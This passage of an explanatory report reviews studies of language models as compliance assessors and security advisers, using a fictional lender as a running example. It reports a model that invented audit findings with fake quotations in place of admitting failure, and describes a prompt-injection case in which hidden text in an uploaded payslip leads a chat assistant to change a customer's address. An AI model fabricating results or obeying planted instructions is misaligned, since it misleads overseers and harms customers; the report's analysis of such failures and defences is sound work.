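| Model | Weighted kappa | Average error | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
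| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.592 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.625 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.658 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.692 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models, matched the experts' median score exactly on 72 of the 120 excerpts and differed from it by more than one point on only seven.

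The last two columns matter at least as much to the lender as the first. o3 mini scored above the experts in 54.2% of excerpts and below them in 1.7%, so as an assessor it would mostly err by giving false reassurance. Gemini 2.5 Pro more often scored below the experts, which would create some unnecessary work for the lender. Asking a model to be strict only partly corrects overscoring. When Marino and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair", its average overscoring fell from 0.46 to 0.13 points, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, apparently because the instruction lowered some scores that had been right.

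Withholding the text of the article lowered GPT-4o's kappa more, to 0.654. Saul-54B, an open model with extra training on legal material, scored 0.596, below all ten general models, although it is also older and smaller than most of them. Similarly, in a newer comparison on a related task, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) put 110 questions about the AI Act to three off-the-shelf assistants and five purpose-built ones, and found that specialist development alone did not guarantee better answers.

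### How firm the yardstick is

The experts' agreement with one another was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. Alpha compares individual experts, while Gemini's kappa of 0.863 compares the model with the median of three experts, which smooths out individual leanings. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the model outperformed the lawyers. Two of the six experts had strong and opposite leanings, with one scoring about 0.9 points low and the other 0.6 points high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786, but the researchers kept all the scores to avoid selecting data after the fact.

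A fairer comparison is to leave out one expert at a time and check whether the model agrees more closely with the remaining experts than that expert did. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this test against all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none. The test used only 60 excerpts, but it suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro could stand in for one of these annotators. It is less clear whether it could stand in for an experienced AI Act lawyer, since hardly any existed and the team included students.

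The experts disagreed most on Articles 10 and 15, so the benchmark is weakest on cybersecurity, where the lender most needs it. The widest split on any excerpt was over a credit-scoring system under Article 9, which one expert scored 1 and the other two scored 5. The median is 5, so a model that agreed with the dissenting expert would be four points out, even if that expert had spotted a real breach that the other two missed. A lender with such a result should read the dissenter's reasons before considering the median.

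The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and the labels reflect the law as it stood in September 2025, before any court had interpreted it. Newer models would probably score higher, although nobody seems to have published a rerun. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, tested 24 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and reported significant weaknesses, but on a different task, recognising legal risks hidden in conversations and scenarios. Better models also won't fix the measure itself, because once a model is as close to the median as a good lawyer would be, a higher score may only mean that it has learned this team's habits.

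### A whole audit, step by step

AIReg-Bench gives the model the relevant text, but an auditor has to find it within a company. Muth and Margraf tested this harder task with IT-Grundschutz, the security method of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The EU's NIS-2 cybersecurity directive now requires thousands of small and medium-sized firms to show that they manage their security risks, and many German firms do so with IT-Grundschutz. Certification takes a lot of manual work.

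The BSI publishes a complete worked example for a fictional manufacturer, RecPlast GmbH, with an expert answer for every stage. Muth and Margraf built a system of five agents, one to analyse the company's documents and four to carry out the audit stages. They ran it with five fairly cheap models because the system was intended for small firms. They scored each stage separately so that an early mistake would not affect the scores for later stages. F1 again combines recall and precision.

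| Stage | Task | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List 134 systems, rooms, processes and other assets | F1 of 52.3% | gpt-oss-120b |
| Dependencies | Find 881 links between them | F1 of 53.8% | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Protection needs | Rate each asset normal, high or very high | Almost no "normal" ratings recognised | All five |
| Modelling | Match assets to the BSI's standard modules | F1 of 50.9% | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
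| Final check | Judge 3,497 requirements | 32% correct | GPT-4.1 |

Muth and Margraf regard asset extraction as the system's strength, but its scores are no better than those for dependencies, which they count as a failure. The most thorough model found 57.3% of the assets in the reference list. A server missing from the inventory gets no patches or monitoring, so a firm that relied on this list would leave a large part of its equipment outside its security plan. The models did not invent assets, however, and every extra item in their inventories appeared in the company's documents. An auditor the researchers interviewed welcomed the extras, since human inventories often miss things like internet-connected vacuum cleaners. The list would still save time as a first draft for somebody who knows the building.

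The models did invent dependencies. They often assumed links that are common in IT, such as a web server connecting to a particular kind of database, without evidence that RecPlast had them. To guard against this, the system checked that the component at the other end of a link existed before accepting it, but this check can't detect a false link between two real components.

Protection needs followed a different pattern. A model rated how badly each business process would suffer from a failure, and ordinary code then passed the ratings on to the equipment the processes rely on, mainly by giving each component the highest need of anything that depends on it. Of 133 availability ratings in the reference, 60 were "normal", and no model recognised more than 4.1% of them. A likely reason is that one exaggerated process rating raises the rating of every server and room that the process relies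 on. GPT-4o mini rated nearly everything "very high", which left only four ratings too low but would lead the company to protect its least important machines as heavily as its most important ones. GPT-4.1 was better at recognising "high" but set 23 ratings too low.

The final check comes closest to what people mean by compliance assessment. For each requirement, the agent retrieved passages from RecPlast's documents and answered "yes", "no", "partially" or "dispensable", with a citation. The best model was right 32% of the time. The reference answer is "yes" for 2,854 of the 3,497 requirements, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored about 82%. GPT-4.1 answered "no" 1,634 times, compared with 97 in the reference answers.

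Muth and Margraf's explanation is that the models could find passages that mention a safeguard but could not tell whether those passages prove the company implemented it. The test may also be partly at fault. If RecPlast's documents contain no proof of a measure that the reference marks as implemented, "no" is a defensible answer, and a human auditor would ask for more evidence.

Models did much better in AIReg-Bench because they did not have to search for information, and the strongest of them were larger and more expensive. They also had to compare one text with another, such as a described testing plan with Article 9, rather than establish facts about a company, such as whether backups run every night. RecPlast's documents are tidier than most firms', so the system's scores may overstate how well it would do elsewhere. Muth and Margraf conclude that the system should prepare material for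 an auditor, who confirms each stage before the next begins.

### Letting ordinary code apply the rules

Some of these errors come from asking the model to do too much at once. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) have the model label what happened in each event in a log, and use conventional code to check whether the sequence of labels breaks a rule.

Take a rule for the lender's chat assistant. After a customer uploads a document with hidden text, the assistant must not change that customer's settings until an analyst has cleared the document. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, the rule is:

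```
always ( hidden -> ( (not change) until cleared ) )
```

The code processes the log one event at a time. After each event, it rewrites the rule as whatever the rest of the log must still satisfy, a technique called progression.

| Time | Event | Label from the model | What the code still requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Customer uploads a payslip with white text | hidden | No change until cleared |
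| 09:01 to 09:40 | Thirty ordinary messages | none | No change until cleared |
| 09:41 | Assistant changes the postal address | change | Rule broken |

The model answers only small questions, such as whether a message changes an address. The code keeps track of earlier events, so it works the same way whether the change comes one message after the upload or a thousand. When events break a rule, the code can list them, which gives an analyst somewhere to start.

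Alamdari and colleagues tested the method, in which a language model labels the events in a log and code checks the labels against the rules. They used logs from AI agents in three simulated settings: delivering packages by truck, cooking a meal and doing a school science experiment. One such rule was "package 2 must arrive before package 1". The method did better in all three settings than having a language model read the whole log and the rules in plain English and report the violations itself. Small models that only labelled events matched or beat the largest models that judged whole logs.

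Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their verdicts, so their difficulty was more in tracking order over time than in recognising single events. A separate experiment with artificial logs showed this more clearly. It tested the rule that event B must follow event A at some point, and varied the distance between the two from 1 step to 1,000. Smaller models began to fail at about 10 steps and eventually did little better than guessing. The strongest models handled this rule, but their accuracy fell in the same way when the rule had many branches.

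The comparison is biased toward the code, because the answer key came from running that same code on perfect labels. A judge that read an ambiguous rule differently therefore lost points. The experiments also didn't include compliance documents. The general lesson is still plausible, and it fits the Code-as-Auditor results in the previous section, where a small model did better when given narrow questions.

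However, the method depends on accurate labels. The researchers prove that the code never reports a false violation if every label is correct. Label accuracy was 98% or more in the science setting but only 77% to 79% in the truck setting, where the largest models did no better than the small ones. Wrong labels can produce wrong results even when the code applies its rules correctly, as wrong ratings did for RecPlast's protection needs. The advantage is that a person can check a label in seconds, whereas checking a verdict on a 400-page file means reading much of the file. The method suits requirements about sequence, such as approvals and deadlines, but not open-ended ones.

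### Invented findings

An assessor that cannot finish its work should report that. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) describes one that made up its results instead.

Researchers planted 450 errors in 150 academic papers. Each paper had one misspelling, one claim with its meaning reversed (for example, "robust" became "fragile"), and one absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers, in three rounds.

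| Round | Papers | Planted errors | Found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single papers | 2 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Small batches | 10 | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| Large batches | 48 | 144 | 4 | 2.8% |

In the third round, the model returned complete tables in the right format, with page numbers and supposed original wording, but most of the content was made up and the output didn't indicate any problem. The findings included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", neither of which appears in any of the papers. The model had evidently generated examples to match the kind of error the researchers were looking for.

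Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to workload but admit that they can't be sure. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address, and it may have failed to open them. In the second round, it had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven papers, and the third round consisted of six batches of eight. One extra paper per batch seems too small a change to explain a fall of that size, so a failure to open the papers is quite likely. They also tested only one model, on its free tier, and ran each round once.

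The cause matters less to the lender than how convincing the output looks. A compliance report based on documents the model never opened can have the same headings, citations and confident tone as a real one. The simplest protection is a short program that searches for every quotation in the cited document and rejects any finding whose quotation isn't there. This check would have rejected the squirrel finding. It would also help to put the text of the documents directly into the prompt, in small batches, and to have the software confirm that each document arrived.

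Matching quotations exposes findings that the model invented but can't reveal problems that it missed. In the first two rounds, the model found nine of the twelve absurd insertions but only six of the twelve reversed claims. These numbers are too small to settle much, but the difference is concerning because a lender's access policy is more likely to contain a sentence that permits what the previous one forbids than an absurd insertion.

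### Nine models, about two votes

A possible remedy for an unreliable model is to ask several models and take the majority answer. If the models make their mistakes independently, nine that are each right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority about 90% of the time.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether language models meet that condition. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, measured how strongly the models' errors coincided, and used a formula from survey statistics to convert the result into an equivalent number of independent votes.

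```
effective votes = n / (1 + (n - 1) * r)
```

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models count as nine votes if r is 0 and as one vote if r is 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding models with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best single member on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas models with independent errors would almost never all be wrong together.

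Choosing models from different companies did little to help. The highest correlation in the panel was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. But ambiguity can't explain them all, because the nine models still counted as only 2.7 votes on the clearer pairs, where at least 80% of people gave the same answer. By a rougher version of the same measure, ten people counted as between four and six votes.

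The task was general language understanding, so the exact figures may not carry over to compliance, but AIReg-Bench offers slight evidence that the problem does. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini, which come from different companies, agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.92, but with the experts at only 0.775 and 0.730. Both scored too high on 42.5% of the excerpts. A lender that used one model to confirm the other's scores would often get the same overly generous score from both.

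A second model is still useful for finding doubtful cases. In Kohli's main test, the majority verdict was right on 90.9% of the pairs where all nine models agreed and 63.1% of the rest. The lender could therefore have a person review every requirement on which two models disagree. The person should also review a sample of those on which they agree, because these include the mistakes that the models share. The person may still miss some of those mistakes.

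### Whether the documents are true

Every test so far assumes that the documents were written honestly, but the people who supply them may have a reason to deceive the assessor. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) found that false material planted in the inputs often corrupted the compliance documents that language models wrote for industrial uses. Marino and colleagues worry that developers may learn to phrase their documentation so that an assessing model approves it.

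Even without an attacker, a good score on AIReg-Bench doesn't show that a model can tell whether documentation is accurate. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini devise breaches, they told it not to produce any that consisted of errors in the documentation, such as lies or missing details. This was sensible for a benchmark, because nobody can check documentation against a fictional system, but it means every excerpt is accurate by design. A score of 5 from the best model therefore means that the system probably complies if everything in the excerpt is true.

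Suppose the lender's documentation describes a poisoning test with 300 fake loans after every retraining, but the engineer who ran it left in March and nobody has run it since. The description is as clear and complete as before, so an assessor that matched the legal experts perfectly would still approve it, and the experts would too if they saw only the documentation.

Human assessors usually have more evidence to work with. They may read source code and interview staff, and the compliance professionals whom Marino and colleagues consulted described assessment as a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators. Software can check some claims directly against the system. The nightly check of model files reads the storage settings, and a similar check could confirm that a new poisoning result exists for each retraining. Other claims are harder to check this way. If the lender has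 documented that a trained employee reviews every refused application, a log can show that somebody clicked "reviewed" each time, but the lender has to talk to the employee to find out whether anyone read the applications.

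## Recommending security controls and giving compliance advice

An assessor determines whether a system meets a requirement, while an adviser recommends what to do. An assessor could read the rules for the lender's chat assistant and report that nobody confirms a change of address with the customer. An adviser would then have to propose a response, such as phoning the customer, removing the assistant's permission to make the change, or accepting the risk. Each can be sensible, and the choice depends on what the lender wants as well as on the facts.

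That makes advice harder to test. Researchers can score a verdict against legal experts' verdicts, as AIReg-Bench did. To test a recommended control properly, they would need to know which attacks would have succeeded without it. Instead, they usually compare the recommendation with what experts chose, or have people or other models grade it.

### From a description to a ranked list

A control recommender typically works in five steps.

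1. Describe the system. The lender's assistant runs on a vendor's language model, reads uploaded documents and can change addresses.
2. Match the description to known threats, here prompt injection.
3. Map each threat to controls that counter it.
4. Rank the controls, since no organisation can afford them all.
5. Explain the ranking so that a person can check it.

Step 2 needs a catalogue of threats. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains two. ATT&CK lists the techniques that attackers use against ordinary company systems, such as moving from one machine to the next. ATLAS lists techniques for attacking AI, including poisoning, adversarial examples, model extraction and prompt injection. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends combining them, because real attacks use techniques from both. For example, a forged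 payslip makes the assistant change an address (ATLAS), and the attacker then uses the redirected post to take over the account (ATT&CK). *ThreMoLIA* (2025), a method for finding threats to applications built on language models, adds a top-ten list from OWASP, a software security group. One item on that list, "excessive agency", in which a model misuses high access privileges, fits the lender's assistant well.

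For step 3, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) maps 15 threats to controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Four of the threats concern the lender, and the last column below applies them to its case.

| Threat | Example controls | What the lender still has to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input validation, least privilege, access enforcement | Which privileges the assistant really needs |
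| Data poisoning | Integrity checks, supplier controls | Fake loans that are genuine records |
| Adversarial examples | Monitoring, input validation, staff training | Split debts that are each valid entries |
| Model theft | Access rules, encryption, login checks | Copying through ordinary applications |

An integrity check detects unauthorized changes to records, so it would pass the fraud ring's loans, which are genuine. Encryption protects the model file but does nothing to prevent model extraction. The mapping is a useful starting point, and according to its source, the choice of specific controls must be based on a risk assessment.

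### Learning from past decisions

Before language models were good enough for this work, researchers tried to automate step 3 by learning from past assessments. *Using machine learning to assist with the selection of security controls* (Bettaieb, Shin and colleagues, 2020) drew on a major international bank's 320 security assessments going back to 2009, of which 255 were usable. Each recorded how critical the project was, what data it handled, which of 22 threats and 154 vulnerabilities applied, and which controls the analysts had chosen from the international standard ISO 27002.

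The researchers trained a separate decision tree for each control. A decision tree is a series of questions that ends in a verdict, here "applies" or "does not apply". The questions for back-ups include whether back-ups were in scope, whether anyone had tested restoring them, and how high the risk of penalties from a third-party dispute was. The question about penalties seems to reflect a coincidence in the bank's records more than a reason to make back-ups, but an analyst can at least see it and object.

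Bettaieb and colleagues then left out one project at a time, trained the trees on the rest and compared the recommendations with the analysts' choices. Average recall was about 94% and average precision about 63%. The trees missed about six in every hundred controls that the analysts had selected, and more than a third of the controls they recommended were ones the analysts had not selected. An analyst can discard an unnecessary suggestion in a minute, so this balance of high recall and lower precision is good for most banks.

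Someone still has to decide how to trade missed controls against superfluous ones. The researchers made the training process treat a missed control as 14 times as bad as a superfluous one. In an earlier comparison, this setting gave 94.5% recall and 60.4% precision, while the same type of tree with a different correction for rare controls gave 76.7% recall and 81.9% precision. The figure of 14 came from how seldom controls applied in the data, which has little to do with how much damage a missing control does.

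The other limits come from relying on history. The bank's catalogue had 134 controls, but the researchers kept only the 83 that analysts had used at least five times, so people still had to decide on the rest unaided. There are also no past decisions to learn from for a new threat such as prompt injection. The analysts' choices served as the correct answers, so if the bank had always wrongly neglected a control, omitting it would count as correct. Six of the bank's analysts reviewed seven of the trees and found them largely consistent with their own reasoning, but their review couldn't reveal anything they had all overlooked.

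### Starting from a diagram or from code

Bettaieb and colleagues assumed that analysts had already identified the threats and vulnerabilities. Newer systems try to automate that part too. Radaideh and Khreis (2026), in *SMSI*, start from an engineering diagram of a system. Ordinary code looks up each software component in a public database of known flaws. A model then matches each flaw to an ATT&CK technique, and a further stage matches the technique to NIST controls, mainly by using a published table. The ranking formula is short:

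```
match    = 0.72 * listed + 0.28 * text_similarity
priority = match * severity
```

Here "listed" is 1 if the published table links the technique to the control and 0 otherwise, and "severity" is the highest score, out of 10, among the flaws concerned. If a flaw has severity 10 and two controls have descriptions equally similar to the technique, at 0.5, the listed control scores 8.6 and the unlisted one scores 1.4.

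For every recommendation, the report shows the chain from component to flaw, technique and control, so an analyst who disagrees can find the wrong link. Wrong links are common, since the best model's first guess at a technique was correct for only 51.8% of 419 flaws. The control lookup is guaranteed perfect precision because the published table it uses was also the answer key. Radaideh and Khreis tried the full system on one invented hospital gateway with nine components and 199 known flaws, and they treat its output as material for an analyst to review.

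For the lender, a system like this would be good at detecting an outdated database server. It would probably miss the payslip attack, because a language model's tendency to follow instructions in documents is not usually listed as a flaw in a particular product version.

*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) starts from source code and relies more on language models. The system describes the application, writes out threats in a fixed pattern (who attacks, with what access, by doing what, to what effect), breaks each threat into steps, matches the steps to a catalogue and proposes a countermeasure for each. On seven sample applications, it produced on average 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models, with some expert review, rated the threats, attack trees and countermeasures between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. Only 29% of the catalogue matches were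 defensible. A single request to the same language model, without the specialised matching component, raised that to 63% but covered fewer threats.

The countermeasures scored surprisingly well, given that the system built them on mostly poor matches. The system may have drawn more on the description of the application than on the catalogue, or the graders may have accepted plausible text too easily.

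ThreatForest pauses at three points so that a specialist can correct the description of the system, answer follow-up questions about it, and review the threats for false alarms, wrong priorities and omissions. The specialist can supply facts that no code repository contains. For example, the lender's code shows that the assistant can change an address, but not that the call centre is already short of staff.

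### One set of facts, three rankings

Radaideh and Khreis's formula has no term for what a control costs or what an attack would cost this organisation. Adding those terms improves the ranking but requires choices that a recommender can't make from data.

Suppose the lender is considering three controls. The figures are invented. "Customers' harm" is the monetary value of whatever customers suffer that the lender does not compensate them for, including lost time and distress.

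| Control | Cost per year | Yearly chance of a successful attack | Lender's loss per attack | Customers' harm per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone customers before changing an address | €60,000 | Falls from 30% to 5% | €200,000 | €400,000 |
| Limit applications from one source | €20,000 | Falls from 20% to 10% | €600,000 | None |
| Review new loan data before retraining | €50,000 | Falls from 2% to 1% | €8,000,000 | None |

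The phone calls counter prompt injection, the limit counters model extraction, and the data review counters poisoning. The yearly value of a control is the loss it averts minus its cost:

```
value = fall_in_chance * (k * lender_loss + w * customer_harm) - cost
```

The weight w is how much the lender cares about a euro of harm to customers compared with a euro of its own losses. The factor k is 1 for ordinary losses and can be higher for losses above €5 million, which might put the lender out of business.

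The phone calls reduce the chance of an attack by 25 percentage points, which averts an average of €50,000 a year in losses to the lender and €100,000 in harm to customers. Their value is a loss of €10,000 if w is 0 (€50,000 minus €60,000) and a gain of €90,000 if w is 1.

| Control | Lender's losses only (w = 0, k = 1) | Customers' harm in full (w = 1, k = 1) | Very large losses doubled as well (w = 1, k = 2) |
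|---|---|---|---|
| Phone customers | −€10,000 (third) | €90,000 (first) | €90,000 (second) |
| Limit applications | €40,000 (first) | €40,000 (second) | €40,000 (third) |
| Review loan data | €30,000 (second) | €30,000 (third) | €110,000 (first) |

Each control ranks first in one case, although the costs, attacks and losses are the same in every case. The phone calls rank above the limit on applications when w exceeds 0.5. When w is 1, the data review ranks first if k exceeds 1.75.

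Better data would improve some of these inputs. For example, complaints and police reports can show what customers lose when a stranger takes over an account. The chance of an attack is harder to estimate, because an attack with a 2% yearly chance happens about once in fifty years, and the lender will never observe whether its review halved that figure. Data can't show how much of its own money the lender should spend to spare a customer one euro of harm, or how much it should pay to avoid a small chance of ruin. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risks to people, so a w of 0 would be hard to defend, but the regulation doesn't specify what w should be.

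A recommender that prints only an ordered list still applies values of w and k, even if nobody chose them. It would be better to show the order under several values. If the same control ranks first under all of them, the lender doesn't need to debate the values. If the order changes, the person who accepts residual risk should choose the values and sign for them.

### Sorting systems by risk level

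An adviser must also know which rules apply, because the law requires some controls regardless of how they rank. Under the AI Act, the applicable rules depend largely on how risky the system's use is. The Commission describes four levels: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk (mainly transparency duties) and minimal-risk.

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues tested this sorting in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (March 2026). They turned the Act's criteria into flowcharts and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, write 339 short scenarios for the four levels. They then gave a smaller model, Mistral Small 3.2, relevant articles of the Act and asked it to name each scenario's level.

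| Level | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited-risk | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal-risk | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The model labelled only 29% of the minimal-risk systems correctly and gave the others a stricter label. Those errors would create needless work, but they are safer than labels that are too lenient. The recall of 0.88 for high-risk systems is more worrying, since about ten of the 86 received another label. If the lender's credit model were labelled limited-risk, the lender might never read Articles 9 and 15.

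Davvetas and colleagues attribute the weak results at the lower levels to the Act, which spells out what is prohibited and high-risk but doesn't clearly define the rest. Their own design may have contributed, because they tied the limited-risk level not only to Article 50, on transparency, but also to Article 10, on data governance, which applies to high-risk systems. Each label records the level that the scenario-writing model was told to aim for, and some scenarios plainly don't match their labels. One describes a system that manipulates social media to influence how people vote, which the researchers concede could count as high-risk or as prohibited. They checked the scenarios themselves and call for legal experts to validate them. Until that happens, the scores show how often one model's classification matches the level another model was told to aim for, which may differ from how a regulator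 would classify the same system.

### Agents that correct the text and policies that revise themselves

Some systems correct compliance problems as well as giving advice. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, October 2026) describes an agent built for Canadian and Quebec law. The agent scores a text's compliance from 0 to 1. If the score is 0.80 or lower, a language model rewrites the text up to three times, and the system refers the case to a person if no rewrite passes.

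In the test, the agent classified all fifteen texts correctly, ten with violations and five without. The researchers calculate that, with so few texts, a perfect result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%. The texts, all statements by invented governments, were also easy to classify. One announced an embargo on all medicine exports, including essential medicines for civilians. No text scored between 0.05 and 0.90, so the test doesn't show how the agent handles borderline cases, where a lender would want help. The agent also gave the model the same general summary of the law for every text, so the model may have recognised the violations without using the legal documents.

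A single annotator decided which texts were compliant and set the expected score ranges. This is enough to test whether the software runs as designed and catches flagrant violations, but not whether a second lawyer would have agreed with the labels, and experts often disagreed with each other on AIReg-Bench. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault draw much the same conclusion about their own work.

They tested only the scoring and left the rewriting for later, though the rewriting matters more for advice. Suppose the lender's privacy policy says that it keeps rejected applications for ten years. A model could replace "ten years" with "no longer than necessary", and the new text would pass even though the old applications were still on the server. A useful adviser would tell the lender to delete the files, or at least to find out why it keeps them.

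Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, proposed in September that security policies should evolve in a similar way. The top layer of their design would use machine learning to find rules that cause many false alarms or that staff routinely bypass, look for new attack patterns in the logs, track legal changes in several jurisdictions, and recommend new policies. They say this approach could support "autonomous policy adjustment", although people would set the policy definitions, thresholds and exceptions.

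Nobody has tested the system, and Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi state that they built no prototype and have no performance data. They reasoned through three types of incident and estimated how quickly the system might have detected each one. Their estimates range from under a second to half an hour.

The proposal also runs into the ranking problem. If employees at the lender keep skipping the phone calls, the logs will record frequent violations of the rule. The rule may be useless, or it may be valuable but tedious. Software that relaxes it to reduce violations has in effect lowered w, the weight on harm to customers, without anyone at the lender deciding to do so.

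### Advice in use

The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* is a free online tool meant to help people find out which of the Act's rules may apply to them. Users answer a series of questions and receive a list of likely duties with links to the articles. In August 2026, the tool was still in beta and available only in English.

The law firm ZwillGen tried the EU's AI Act compliance checker and reports in *The EU’s AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) that it works well for people who already understand their system in legal terms. But users must state whether they are a provider or a deployer, which is the question the firm's clients need the most help with. Users unsure whether they have an "AI system" see five parts of the legal definition and apparently have to tick every one for the Act to apply. If one part is in doubt, a cautious company might tick it and take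 on unnecessary duties, while a bolder one might leave it blank and conclude that it has no duties. ZwillGen recommends using the checker to find the right articles and then consulting a lawyer.

The European Commission's *Legal notice* describes the information on the site as general, "not necessarily comprehensive, complete, accurate or up to date", and not legal advice. The Czech telecoms regulator CTU adds on its *Calculator* page that the checker's output is not an official position of the Commission. These disclaimers are honest, but they mean that a small lender without a lawyer gains little advice it can rely on.

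In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners, built on Microsoft's cloud service and drawing on more than 2,000 official web pages. A March 2024 investigation by the news outlet The Markup, republished as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), found that the chatbot gave unlawful advice on several subjects. It told landlords that they could refuse tenants with rent vouchers, employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, and restaurants that they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. One reporter got the right answer about vouchers, but when ten of the outlet's staff asked the same question, all ten got the wrong answer.

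Days later, in tests by the Associated Press, the chatbot also suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged errors but kept the tool running. The city strengthened the warning on the page, which now read, "Do not use its responses as legal or professional advice" (THE CITY, 2024). The city had introduced the chatbot as a source of trusted information on complying with regulations, so it was now warning users against relying on the tool for its main purpose.

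The problems lasted. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how the chatbot declined to answer a question about business waste, then answered it in detail when auditors repeated it. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The technology office claimed more than 95% accuracy, but the auditors got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025 when they divided by the number of questions people had actually asked. Of the 70 users who rated an answer that summer, 50 rated it negatively. Those 70 were a small and probably dissatisfied fraction of the people who asked more than 2,200 questions, so their ratings don't show the true error rate either.

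In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February. It had stayed online for almost two years after the first investigation.

### Why bad advice lasts

Some wrong advice comes from missing facts about the user. New York's voucher rule has an exception for small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives, so a chatbot should ask a landlord about the building before answering. If it always answers at once, it will give some landlords the wrong answer, even with a perfect copy of the law. The lender has the same difficulty with the Commission's checker, because it is both provider and deployer of its credit model but has a different relationship to the assistant it built on a vendor's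 model.

Law also changes faster than the tools that explain it. The chatbot gave the wrong answer on cash more than three years after the city council had changed the law. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties shows how little time there can be to update them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and the EU published the final text on 24 July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Davvetas and colleagues correctly gave the original dates in March, but an adviser built on their text now will repeat dates that no longer apply. Retrieving the official text when a question is asked helps, but on 26 July it would still have produced the old deadline, whereas a good lawyer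 would have mentioned that a change was coming.

Duties can also conflict. Data protection law generally entitles a customer to obtain all the data the lender holds about him, but if the lender has reported him for suspected money laundering, EU law forbids it to tell him so. A tool that looks up one requirement at a time could describe the right of access correctly and still lead the lender to commit an offence. The law settles which duty prevails in that case. It gives less guidance on how long to keep old loan applications, which the security engineer needs to trace a poisoning attack and the privacy officer wants to delete, so someone has to choose a retention period and record the reasons.

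None of these errors has an immediate consequence when the user follows the advice. A restaurant that stops taking cash may not learn of the mistake until an inspector visits, and The Markup found it hard to know whether anyone had acted on the chatbot's answers. User ratings are a poor way to detect these errors for the same reason. A landlord who is told he may refuse tenants with vouchers has received a clear, quick and perhaps welcome answer, so he has no reason to mark it as unhelpful.

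The lender can look for such errors before an inspector does. It could have a lawyer write fifty questions with known answers, including some that depend on a fact the question leaves out and some about rules that changed in the past month. Ten employees could then put each question to the adviser in their own words. The Markup tested the city's system in roughly this way after the launch. Finding the errors earlier would have cost the city far less.

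## Testing a deployed model and updating its defences automatically

Engineers can detect a bad filter much sooner than bad compliance advice, and they can count the test attacks the filter missed. This fast feedback has let them automate defence adaptation far more than compliance advice.

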